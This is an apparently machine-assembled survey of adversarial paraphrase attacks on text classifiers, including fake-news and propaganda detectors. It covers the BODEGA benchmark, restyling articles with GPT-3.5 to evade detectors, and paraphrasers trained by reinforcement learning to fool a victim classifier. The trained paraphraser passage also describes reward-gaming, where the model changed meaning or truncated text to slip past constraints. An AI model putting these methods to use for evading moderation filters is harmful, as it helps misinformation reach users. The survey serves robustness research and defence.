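# Adversarial paraphrase attacks on text classifiers and their decomposition into small edits

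## What an adversarial paraphrase is and how it is scored

An adversarial paraphrase is a rewording of a text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but changes a text classifier's decision. Text classifiers are programs that sort writing into categories, for example to detect spam or propaganda. Large platforms use them to filter posts, sometimes before human review and sometimes instead of it, so someone whose post is rejected has a reason to reword it and try again. To find out how much rewording a filter can withstand, researchers imitate this behaviour on classifiers they have trained themselves. They call the classifier under attack the victim.

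### From probabilities to a decision

A typical two-class classifier computes two raw scores for a text, z₀ and z₁, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function: p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁) and p₀ = 1 − p₁. It then chooses a label by comparing p₁ with a threshold, usually 0.5. Texts whose p₁ equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and an attack succeeds when it moves a text across this boundary.

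Changing a single word can be enough to flip a classifier's decision. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a sentence from a propaganda corpus that opens with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to defend the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. The victim classifier, a small neural network, labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An automatic attack tried 26 reformulations and ended with one that replaced "Despite" with "Given". The network then labelled the sentence "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty, so the probability of propaganda fell by almost fifty points. The new word arguably alters the logic of the sentence a little, but the attack kept the loaded phrase about hysteria, which is presumably what a human annotator would object to.

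A paraphrase can change a classifier's decision because the classifier learns any patterns in its training texts that predict the labels, and ordinary training does not require it to give two sentences with the same meaning the same probability. For example, a classifier might learn to spot partisan news from articles labelled according to which outlet published them. It cannot look up facts, so it can only learn habits of style that differ between outlets, and a paraphrase changes style. When Przybyła and colleagues inspected successful attacks by hand, they concluded that their propaganda classifier appeared to depend on stylistic features. In a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico, changing "homes" to "houses" flipped the decision.

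*PSF-Med* (2026) examines a medical model that answers questions about images, and traces some of the changes in its answers when a question is reworded to one internal feature. Formal clinical wordings ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") raised the feature's activation to between 280 and 386, while casual ones ("Does this show a big heart?") left it below 50. With the feature active, the model shifted towards a conservative "No". Matched questions ruled out a reaction to particular words such as "evidence", so the likely trigger is register. The model is not a text classifier, but it illustrates by analogy how wording can affect an output separately from content.

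### Whole rewrites, atomic edits and queries

An *adversarial example* is a changed input that keeps its meaning for a reader but gets a different decision from the classifier. There are two ways to make one out of a paraphrase, and a sentence from Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, serves to show both. The original is:

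> The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent.

A language model rewrote it as:

> The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease.

In an attack by *whole rewrite*, the attacker submits the second sentence as it stands. The rewrite makes three separate replacements: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". Each is an *atomic edit*, meaning that it replaces one contiguous run of words with another and that an attacker can apply it without the others. A *variant* is the original with one or more of these edits applied. Three edits that do not overlap give 2³ − 1 = 7 variants, including the whole rewrite. If changing "discontent" to "unease" is enough to flip the classifier's prediction, the other two replacements were unnecessary.

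To find that out, the attacker submits the text to the victim. Each submission is a *query*, and the *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker may make for one text. A social network would probably block an account that posted thousands of versions of the same article, and Przybyła and colleagues estimate that platforms allow between 10 and 100 submissions a day. Most of the researchers' tests use a budget of 50 queries per text. That is enough to try about two replacements per word in a sentence of two dozen words, but not even one per word in a 700-word article.

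The information an attacker gets from each query matters as much as the number of queries. With *score feedback*, the attacker sees the probability of each class and can tell that a variant has lowered the probability of the current label from 95% to 70%, even though the label has not changed. With *label-only feedback*, the attacker sees only the decision, so every failed variant looks the same. Most of the research assumes score feedback, though Przybyła and colleagues concede that an ordinary user would typically see only a notice of rejection. They defend the choice by arguing that a company testing its own filter has the scores and an outsider does not, which makes the method more useful for defence than for abuse. However, results with score feedback are likely to overstate how easily an outside attacker could fool the filter.

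### When a changed text counts as a valid example

Scoring an adversarial paraphrase requires a standard for whether it keeps the original text's meaning. In image recognition, where the study of adversarial examples began, an attacker can alter pixels by amounts too small to see. Text has no equivalent, since any changed word is visible. By 2020 researchers had published many attacks on text classifiers with high reported success rates, each using its own definition of an acceptable change.

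Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a common definition. An attack must fool the model and must also satisfy a set of yes-or-no constraints on the pair of texts. They illustrated the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Meaning: "a winter's day" breaks it.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" breaks it, although the sense survives.
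- Not arousing suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and is passable English, but a reader will suspect that somebody has tampered with the line.
- Overlap: the new text must stay close to the old one character by character, which rules out a heavily misspelt version.

The constraints on an attack depend on the case. A plagiarised essay needs correct grammar to get past a checker. The uploader of a pirated document does not need to hide the changes, because people who download it know about them and do not mind. An edit can also preserve the meaning but change the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that separates modern from early modern English. Morris and colleagues also noted that general paraphrase attacks, unlike those that swap synonyms or characters, do not aim for overlap with the original text, which matters for the scoring method described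 below.

They then checked two leading attacks of the time against this list. TextFooler and GeneticAttack both replaced words with supposed synonyms taken from a space of word vectors where words of similar meaning lie close together. For each attack on each dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

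The individual cases are worse than the averages suggest. One paraphrase changed a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Another changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

In the suspicion test, judges tried to tell real film reviews from altered ones in a shuffled mix. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 430 of 1,000 altered reviews for real ones, so an attacker using these examples would have been caught more than half the time.

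Morris and colleagues then tightened the thresholds. They used further surveys to find the level at which people agree that two words or two sentences mean the same. This gave a minimum cosine similarity (a measure of closeness between vectors, with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 for sentences and 0.9 for words, compared with the 0.5 that TextFooler had accepted for words. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. Ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and judges spotted altered reviews only 58.8% of the time, but the attack succeeded far less often. Against BERT, a Google language model that was then the standard basis for classifiers, it had changed 85.0% of decisions on long film reviews and now changed 13.9%. On business reviews the rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Across five datasets, the drop ranged from 71 to 88 percentage points.

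Most of that loss came from the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other rules, success climbed back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the grammar check added less than two points. Most of the earlier attacks' success had come from replacements that people do not accept as synonyms.

On short film reviews, replacing TextFooler's search procedure with GeneticAttack's raised success from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose thresholds and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones. Tightening the thresholds had a much larger effect, lowering success by about eighty percentage points with either search procedure. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the standard of validity is also reported.

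These figures come from older attacks that picked synonyms from a table of vectors, before language models could produce fluent paraphrases on request. Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that kept meaning and grammar. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a later human study of word-based attacks, also found that they kept meaning poorly. Participants rated how well meaning was preserved at 2.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and no attack averaged above 2.67. They rated clarity at 2.60, and the less clear a text was, the more often they thought a computer had written it. The constraints are therefore not independent, because an edit that muddles the meaning also tends to look suspicious.

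### The BODEGA test framework

Much of the work on misinformation filters uses BODEGA, a test bed that Przybyła and colleagues built to compare different attacks on the same classifiers and texts. Each of its four tasks has two classes, credible and non-credible. The lengths below are averages from a later study by Przybyła and colleagues.

| Task | One text consists of | Average length in words | Texts to attack | Non-credible means |
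|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda recognition | A sentence from a newspaper article | 24.4 | 416 | The sentence contains a propaganda technique |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | 41.3 | 405 | The evidence refutes the claim |
| Rumour detection | A Twitter post with its replies | 320.4 | 415 | The thread starts from a rumour |
| Hyperpartisan news | A news article | 708.6 | 400 | The article comes from a hyperpartisan source |

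Besides length, the tasks differ in how freely an attacker can reword the text. Propaganda and partisan news are largely matters of style, which leaves room for rewording, but fact checking depends on specific details. One refuted claim in the journal version of *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* is that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica, and it is hard to change the informative words in that sentence without making a different claim. BODEGA also lets the attacker change every part of the input, including the Wikipedia evidence and other people's replies in a thread. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that vandals do edit Wikipedia and that anonymous accounts can post replies, but it gives the attacker more freedom than the author of a single false claim would normally have.

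An attack in BODEGA can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack starts only from non-credible texts that the classifier has caught and tries to get them classified as credible, as a propagandist would want. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's decision in either direction, even by pushing a harmless text into the non-credible class or correcting a classifier's mistake. Because only about 29% of the sentences in the propaganda data contain propaganda, an untargeted success rate on that task is a better measure of how unstable the classifier is than of how much propaganda would get past it.

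### The BODEGA score

The usual way to measure an attack is to fix a minimum similarity and count the successes, as Morris and colleagues did. Przybyła and colleagues saw no principled way to choose that minimum for something as subtle as credibility, and turned the procedure round. They demand a changed decision and then grade how similar the text has remained. For an original x and a changed text x*:

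BODEGA score(x, x*) = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. Averaged over all texts, it is simply the success rate. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a trained model that compares two sentences and returns a number that BODEGA restricts to the range from 0 to 1. For longer texts BODEGA matches each sentence with its closest counterpart, scores the pairs and takes the mean. Character similarity depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters that turns one text into the other:

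character similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose an attack changes the decision on a text with a semantic similarity of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.90. The score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If the decision had stayed the same, the score would be 0, no matter how good the paraphrase was. If the attack scores 0.72 on 40 texts out of 100 and fails on the other 60, its average score is (40 × 0.72 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 0.288.

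Very different attacks can have the same average. An attack that succeeds on 80 texts, with both similarities at a mediocre 0.60, scores 0.36 each time and also averages 0.288. Whether it is the more alarming attack or almost worthless depends on whether readers would accept its output. BODEGA therefore reports the three components alongside the product, averaging the two similarities over successful cases only. It also reports the mean number of queries, but sets no limit on them.

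The character term favours small changes by definition. In the sentence about food prices, replacing only "discontent" with "unease" takes 9 character operations on a text of 69 characters, which gives a character similarity of 0.87. The whole rewrite takes 28 operations and gets 0.59. If both variants fooled the classifier and BLEURT gave each 0.80, the single edit would score 0.70 and the rewrite 0.48, even if a reader found them equally faithful or preferred the rewrite. The rewrite could not score above 0.59 even with a perfect semantic similarity of 1.

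The BODEGA score includes character similarity because some attacks replace letters with lookalikes, as when "call" becomes "ca||", and a measure of meaning alone may score such a change too low even though a reader barely notices it. For paraphrases, the term is a drawback because it makes the overlap constraint that Morris and colleagues had treated as optional part of every score. Comparing whole rewrites with atomic edits by BODEGA score alone therefore favours the edits, most strongly in short texts. In an article of 4,000 characters, the same 28 operations would leave the character similarity at 0.993, and the term would hardly matter.

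A paraphraser can score low because it loses the meaning of the text, not only because of the character term. In BODEGA's own tests, SCPN, an older system that rewords the entire text, changed the classifier's decision on 82% of the news articles, but its score rounded to 0.00. Its character similarity was 0.02, but its semantic similarity was also only 0.09, so its outputs could hardly have passed as paraphrases of the articles.

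An adversarial example can score highly even when it changes the meaning of the text. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-scoring examples in each task from one pairing of attack and victim, 80 in all, and judged that 82.5% had kept the original meaning closely enough for the label to remain correct. Too much had changed in 8 of the 20 rumour threads, 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts and one of the 20 news articles, but in none of the propaganda sentences. One fact-checking example turned the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a film from 1986 into the claim that it is from 1987. The edit changes a single character, so the character similarity is close to 1, and the BLEURT score was still high enough to leave the example in the top 20. But the new claim is false, so a classifier that changes its verdict from "supported" to "refuted" is correct. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat!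 Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in a competition built on BODEGA, where the two entries with the highest average scores had kept the meaning in only 11% and 7% of the fact-checking examples that people judged.

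## Whole rewrites by a language model, with and without training against the classifier

In the simplest whole-rewrite attack, a language model rewords the text once, without any information from the victim classifier. The attack therefore works only if ordinary rewording happens to remove something the classifier relies on, which in fake-news detection is often the writing style.

### Restyled news articles

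*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 fake-news detectors on articles restyled by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model rewrote each fake article in the style of CNN and each real article in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The articles came from three collections: PolitiFact (450 articles on politics), GossipCop (7,916 on celebrities) and Labeled Unreliable News, or LUN (7,500, mostly on politics). Each collection was half real and half fake, and a fifth of it was the test set.

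Wu and colleagues trained ten of the detectors on these collections. Four of the ten were designed to detect fake news, and six were general language models, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task. The other three detectors were chat models, which they asked whether an article was real or fake.

They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Each class's F1 combines precision (the share of articles given that label that belong to the class) with recall (the share of articles in the class that the detector finds). When half the articles are fake, random guessing scores about 50 and giving every article the same label scores 33.3. The table shows three of the detectors, followed by SheepDog, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose.

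| Detector | PolitiFact, original → restyled | GossipCop, original → restyled | LUN, original → restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (convolutional network) | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B (chat model, not trained on the task) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

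The paper's headline decline of up to 38% is a drop of 38.3 percentage points for LLaMA2-13B on LUN. That model was not trained on the task and was already a weak detector. Among the trained detectors, the largest drop was 31.8 points, also on LUN. On GossipCop, the trained detectors lost only 2.6 to 5.9 points.

The damage was worst on LUN because style and label are closely linked there. Its fake half consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a recognisable style, so a detector can do well in training by learning that sensational writing is fake and sober writing is real. Rewriting the fake articles soberly and the real ones sensationally makes this rule give the wrong answer. For example, RoBERTa correctly flagged a LUN article claiming that cannabis oil cures cancer, but accepted two restyled versions as real news even though they made the same false claim.

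However, the drop in F1 does not measure how many fake articles would get past a filter. The test also rewrites real news in a tabloid style and counts the resulting false alarms, whereas someone spreading false stories would restyle only the false ones. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with other publishers, which partly separates the two effects. When they replaced the *National Enquirer* with *The Sun* and left the fake articles in the style of CNN, RoBERTa's score on LUN rose from 52.5 to 68.3. Replacing CNN with *The New York Times* changed the score by only about one point. More than half of RoBERTa's loss on LUN therefore depended on which tabloid the real news imitated.

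### Training on restyled articles

SheepDog tries to break the link between style and label during training. For every training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a lurid tone. The detector, RoBERTa by default, makes a prediction for the original and for both rewrites, and training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

The first term is the usual penalty for mislabelling the original. L_style measures how far the predictions for the two rewrites diverge from the prediction for the original, and it is zero when all three agree. L_attr comes from an additional task, in which the detector learns to predict which of four faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 has marked in each fake article.

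Nearly all of the benefit came from the rewrites. On restyled LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6 in full, 84.8 without the notes on faults, and 53.3 without the rewrites, which was barely better than plain RoBERTa. SheepDog also beat RoBERTa by eleven points on the original LUN articles. The publishers in LUN's test set do not appear in its training set, so stylistic habits learned from particular publishers were of little use even before the attack.

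GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the test attacks, so the detector might only have become used to GPT-3.5's phrasing. But when Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with LLaMA2-13B in SheepDog, the detector still scored 81.9 on restyled LUN, which suggests that familiarity with one model's phrasing accounts for only a small part of the gain. Tone mattered more than the choice of model. SheepDog scored about 86 when all the lurid rewrites were "sensational" and about 77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". The defence seems to work best when the training styles resemble the attacker's.

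A restyled article may no longer make the same claims as the original. To check this, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the same model that had written the rewrites, summarise the central claim of each version and judge whether each claim followed from the other.

### Paraphrased factual claims

Fact-checking should be harder to attack this way, since it depends less on style. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tests this. The paper mainly studies persuasive rewording, but compares it with six simpler changes, none of which uses feedback from the classifier.

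The claims are about facts in Wikipedia and come from two datasets, FEVER, where a claim has about 8 words, and FEVEROUS, where it has about 25. One version of each classifier takes only the claim as input, and the other also takes the correct evidence. The attacks change only the claim, whereas BODEGA also lets an attacker edit the evidence.

Leite and colleagues classify four of the six changes as lexical. Synonym substitution replaces about a tenth of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Character perturbation adds typing errors to about a tenth of the words, and word swap exchanges the positions of pairs of words. Back-translation translates the claim into German and back into English, so it can alter the whole sentence. For the other two changes, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, writes either a neutral paraphrase or a more conversational version.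 The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

| Change to the claim | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 94.3 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Synonym substitution | 75.5 | 84.5 | 62.9 | 85.7 |
| Character perturbation | 76.7 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 87.7 |
| Word swap | 79.2 | 92.9 | 62.9 | 89.4 |
| Back-translation | 79.7 | 92.2 | 63.9 | 88.5 |
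| Neutral paraphrase | 75.7 | 91.2 | 62.9 | 88.2 |
| Informal restyling | 77.6 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 87.5 |

With evidence, RoBERTa lost 3.1 points on FEVER and 1.2 on FEVEROUS to the neutral paraphrase, and 4.2 and 1.9 to informal restyling. It lost more to crude synonym substitution, 9.8 and 3.7 points. Leite and colleagues found much the same with two larger classifiers. On FEVER with evidence, Llama-3-8B lost 3.6 points to the neutral paraphrase and 8.8 to synonym substitution, and Mistral-7B lost 3.8 and 8.1.

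The extra errors from replacing words don't show that it is the better attack. Random synonyms can change what a claim asserts, as in the older attacks that Morris and colleagues checked, and the original label may then be wrong. Leite and colleagues describe manually checking the labels for their persuasive rewrites, but not for these six baselines, so it is unclear how many of the extra errors are real.

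When the classifier was given only the claim, without evidence, the paraphrase was almost as damaging on FEVER as the synonyms (5.7 points against 5.9), probably because the classifier then had to rely more on the claim's wording.

An attacker who can choose among many rewrites does far better than these averages suggest. Leite and colleagues' persuasive rewrites use 15 rhetorical techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. On average, they cut RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER with evidence from 94.3% to 76.4%. Most of the drop came from true claims. RoBERTa rejected 39.2% of the true claims it had previously accepted, but accepted only 7.0% of the false claims it had previously rejected. When the attacker could try every technique on a claim and keep the most damaging version, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

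That last figure probably makes the classifier look worse than it is. In a manual check, about 90% of the rewrites kept their original label, and most of the others had become too vague to verify. If these failures were independent, the chance that a claim has at least one faulty rewrite among its 15 would be 1 − 0.902¹⁵, or 79%. An attacker who chooses the most damaging rewrite will often choose a faulty one.

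### Paraphrasers trained against a victim

An attacker can train the paraphraser to produce rewrites that fool a given classifier, instead of choosing among ordinary ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a formula assigns each rewrite a reward and training makes highly rewarded rewrites more probable. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a paraphraser built on T5, a Google model that turns one text into another.

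Their reward depends on how much confidence the classifier loses in the correct label. Let f(x)_y be the probability that the classifier gives the correct label y for the original text x, and f(x′)_y the probability it gives the same label for the rewrite x′. The reward is:

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × (f(x)_y − f(x′)_y)))

Here δ is 1 if the rewrite satisfies every constraint and 0 if it breaks any of them. There are five constraints:

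- A model trained to detect contradictions must put the probability that the rewrite contradicts the original below 0.2.
- The cosine similarity between vectors for the two sentences must be at least 0.8.
- A model trained on judgements of grammar must find the rewrite acceptable with a probability of at least 0.5.
- The lengths must not differ by more than 30 characters.
- The rewrite must not add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end.

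Suppose a rewrite satisfies all five constraints and lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.75. Its reward is 35 × 0.20 = 7. If it breaks any constraint, the reward is 0. A fall of 0.29 gives the maximum reward of 10, even if the classifier's decision does not change.

Two adjustments keep training stable. Some texts are easy to attack, so a high reward for them says little about the rewrite. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract b(x), the average reward of recent rewrites of the same text. They also subtract a penalty, D_KL, which grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from those of the original paraphraser. This gives:

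R(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − b(x) − 0.4 × D_KL

Training minimises −R × log π(x′|x), where π(x′|x) is the probability that the model writes x′ when given x. This makes the rewrite more probable if R is positive and less probable if R is negative.

After training, the model writes 48 rewrites of each new text, and the attack succeeds if at least one of them satisfies the constraints and changes the classifier's decision. Roth and colleagues tested this against sentiment classifiers, using short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and sentences from financial news. With beam search, the original paraphraser succeeded on 14.5% of the film reviews and 11.3% of the financial sentences, and the trained one succeeded on 85.5% and 88.1%. The trained model's rates come from the best of three training runs, as judged on separate validation texts, and results varied a good deal between runs. The running text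 of the paper gives lower best rates, 61.9% and 82.0%.

Roth and colleagues also ran attacks that search over individual words under the same constraints:

| Attack | Film reviews: success (queries per text) | Financial sentences: success (queries per text) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE-R, which takes replacement words from a language model | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
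| Strongest search attack tested | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

With about 50 queries per film review, the trained paraphraser clearly beat the other word-by-word attacks and came close to the strongest one, which used many times more queries. The gap was smaller on TREC, a dataset of questions classified by the kind of answer they call for. Against a BERT classifier, the trained paraphraser succeeded on 95.8% of questions, compared with 91.2% for the strongest search attack, which used 150 queries, and 88.5% for BAE-R, which used 32.

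### How trained rewrites lose the original meaning

Changing a text's meaning is often the easiest way to change a classifier's decision, so training pushes the model towards whatever changes of meaning the constraints fail to catch. Roth and colleagues had to adjust the reward repeatedly in early experiments. At one stage the model softened its sentences by adding contrast phrases at either end. At another it wrote very short sentences, for example reducing a film review to the title. The last two of the five constraints were added because of these behaviours.

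During training, the model also produced rewrites that changed the original's meaning. One film review read "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". Some rewrites stopped after "well-intentioned", which left only the praise, and others deleted "fails to", which reversed the verdict. The model also inserted phone numbers, switched a few words into French and repeated phrases.

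Some questionable rewrites passed all the constraints. In one financial sentence, net sales had decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. In a successful rewrite, they "were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59", which removes the word for the decline and truncates the earlier figure. On TREC, "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?" Roth and colleagues present this rewrite as close to the original in meaning, but the new question could well be a request for directions rather than a location, and the classifier's task is to distinguish between such questions.

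Three of the paper's authors judged whether rewrites of 41 financial sentences kept the original sentiment, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that 59% of the trained paraphraser's successful rewrites did, compared with 50% for the strongest search attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the gain from training came from changes of meaning. Multiplying the success rate by 0.59 would not correct for this, because the trained model found an average of 27.6 successful rewrites per financial sentence, and only one of them has to keep the sentiment for the attack on that sentence to count.

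Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, took a different approach to meaning in their method TPRL, short for Targeted Paraphrasing via Reinforcement Learning. They started from FLAN-T5, a later version of T5, and first taught it to paraphrase from about 77,000 sentence pairs, chosen because the two sentences mean roughly the same but share few words and put them in a different order. They then trained it against a classifier with this reward:

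r = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × MI

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label for the rewrite. MI, for mutual implication, is the average of the probability that the original implies the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implies the original. Kassem and Saad preferred it to ordinary similarity scores because those can rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as close in meaning, although neither implies the other. They also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, as Roth and colleagues do.

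The weakness of this reward is that the two terms can compensate for each other. Consider three rewrites:

- A faithful paraphrase that leaves the classifier 95% sure of the correct label earns 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525.
- A rewrite that fools the classifier completely but has nothing to do with the original earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- A rewrite that fools it completely and drops an important detail, so that the original implies the rewrite but not the reverse, earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

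So the model gets a higher reward for a half-faithful rewrite that fools the classifier than for a faithful one that doesn't. Roth and colleagues' reward would be zero for a rewrite that broke a constraint, however well it fooled the classifier. Kassem and Saad discard finished examples with an MI below 0.5, but the third rewrite would just pass. They acknowledge that combining two goals in a single number is a limitation.

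Their human check supports this. Three annotators judged 36 of TPRL's rewrites of film reviews and found that 72% had kept the sentiment, although the average MI on that dataset was above 85%. Two earlier methods of rewriting whole sentences did worse with the same annotators. SCPN, which also did badly in BODEGA's tests, kept the sentiment in 51.5% of cases, and StyleAdv, which rewrites sentences in styles such as poetry or the Bible, in 32.2%. TPRL's 72% is not directly comparable with the 59% for Roth and colleagues' paraphraser, because the texts, annotators and instructions were all different.

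### What training costs in queries

The figure of 48 queries per text leaves out the queries used in training. Roth and colleagues' settings allow a rough estimate of these. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the model wrote one rewrite for each of 2,972 film reviews. It then wrote 48 more for each of them, to update the average reward b(x), and 48 for each of 367 validation reviews, to measure progress. If the classifier scored all of them, one epoch took:

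2,972 + 48 × (2,972 + 367) = 163,244 queries

Training could run for up to 100 epochs, or 16.3 million queries, and the same calculation for the financial sentences gives up to 15 million. These are upper limits, because training often stopped early and a rewrite that breaks a constraint gets no reward regardless of the classifier's output, so it doesn't need to be submitted. Even one epoch is far more than an outsider could run against a platform. At 100 submissions a day, the top of the range that Przybyła and colleagues consider realistic, it would take about four and a half years.

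The trained model used 928 fewer queries per film review than the strongest search attack. If training took the full 16.3 million queries, the model would save queries overall only after attacking about 17,600 texts. TPRL's settings also imply about 208,000 training queries for its smallest film-review dataset, based on thirty passes through 6,920 training sentences with one scored rewrite per sentence in each pass.

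Training against the target classifier is therefore mainly an option for its owner, who can query it without limit. An outsider would have to train against a substitute and hope the rewrites also work on the real target, or have a language model revise its rewrites in response to feedback during the attack.

### Retraining classifiers on the rewrites

Kassem and Saad designed TPRL mainly to improve classifiers. They generated rewrites of the training texts, gave each rewrite the label of its original and trained new classifiers on the originals and rewrites together. They tested five classifiers on five datasets covering film reviews, news topics, offensive tweets and hate speech. Accuracy on the original test sets rose in 19 of the 23 combinations they report, usually by less than 1.5 points. DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, gained the most, going from 89.5% to 92.3% on hate speech.

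Accuracy on TPRL's own rewrites improved more but remained low, rising from 35–42% across the five classifiers before retraining to 42–49% afterwards. Without retraining, the same classifiers labelled at least 63% of an untrained paraphraser's rewrites correctly. Some of the remaining errors on TPRL's rewrites may be due to wrong labels, since the human check suggests that roughly a quarter of these rewrites no longer deserve the original's label.

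Rewrites aimed at one classifier often helped others. On film reviews, DeBERTa reached 96.2% with rewrites aimed at BERT-large and 95.8% with rewrites aimed at itself. One set of rewrites could therefore help defend several classifiers, but this does not show that rewrites trained against one classifier would fool another.

Retraining a classifier on the output of an attack that often changes the meaning can make it less accurate on ordinary text. After training on StyleAdv's rewrites, BERT-base classified 54% of such rewrites correctly, up from 31%, but its accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell from 90.9% to 87.9%. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on those reviews fell from 93.7% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. If only a third of StyleAdv's rewrites keep the original sentiment, as the annotators found, then most of the added training examples had the wrong label.

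## Search over word and sentence replacements

An attacker who lacks the resources to train a paraphraser can instead list acceptable replacements for the words or sentences of a text and search for a combination that changes the classifier's decision. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) states this as an optimisation problem. A text is a list of units, each with a few possible replacements. The attacker looks for the set S of at most m positions that maximises f(S), the highest probability of the wrong class achievable by changing only the units at those positions.

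Lei and colleagues give the example "I like to eat lunch in this cafe". Six of its eight words have two or three replacements each, and one combination gives "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Even these short lists allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 versions, including the original. A whole article has far too many versions to try them all. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best combination in a practical amount of time.

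### The guarantee for greedy search

The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which adds at each step the single edit that helps most and never goes back. It works well if f is *submodular*, meaning that each added edit helps less the more edits are already in place. Formally, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any position x outside Y:

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)

The function f also never decreases as S grows, because the attacker can always leave a position unchanged. For a function with both properties, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

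Suppose the best m edits together gain an amount G. Since edits help most when they come first, their separate gains add up to at least G, so at least one of them gains at least G/m by itself. Greedy search picks an edit at least as good as that one. The same argument applies at every later step, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to G. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. With two edits, this bound is 25%, so greedy search achieves at least 75% of the best gain.

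This guarantee covers the score but not the classifier's decision. If the best pair of edits raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.10 to 0.60, greedy search is only guaranteed to reach 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.475, and at that score the classifier would keep its original label.

Lei and colleagues present proofs that f is submodular for two simplified networks:

- A convolutional network passes filters over short windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response and adds these responses up. The windows must not overlap, the weights in the final sum must not be negative, and no permitted replacement may lower a filter's response. The network has no softmax layer and no dropout (the random switching-off of units).
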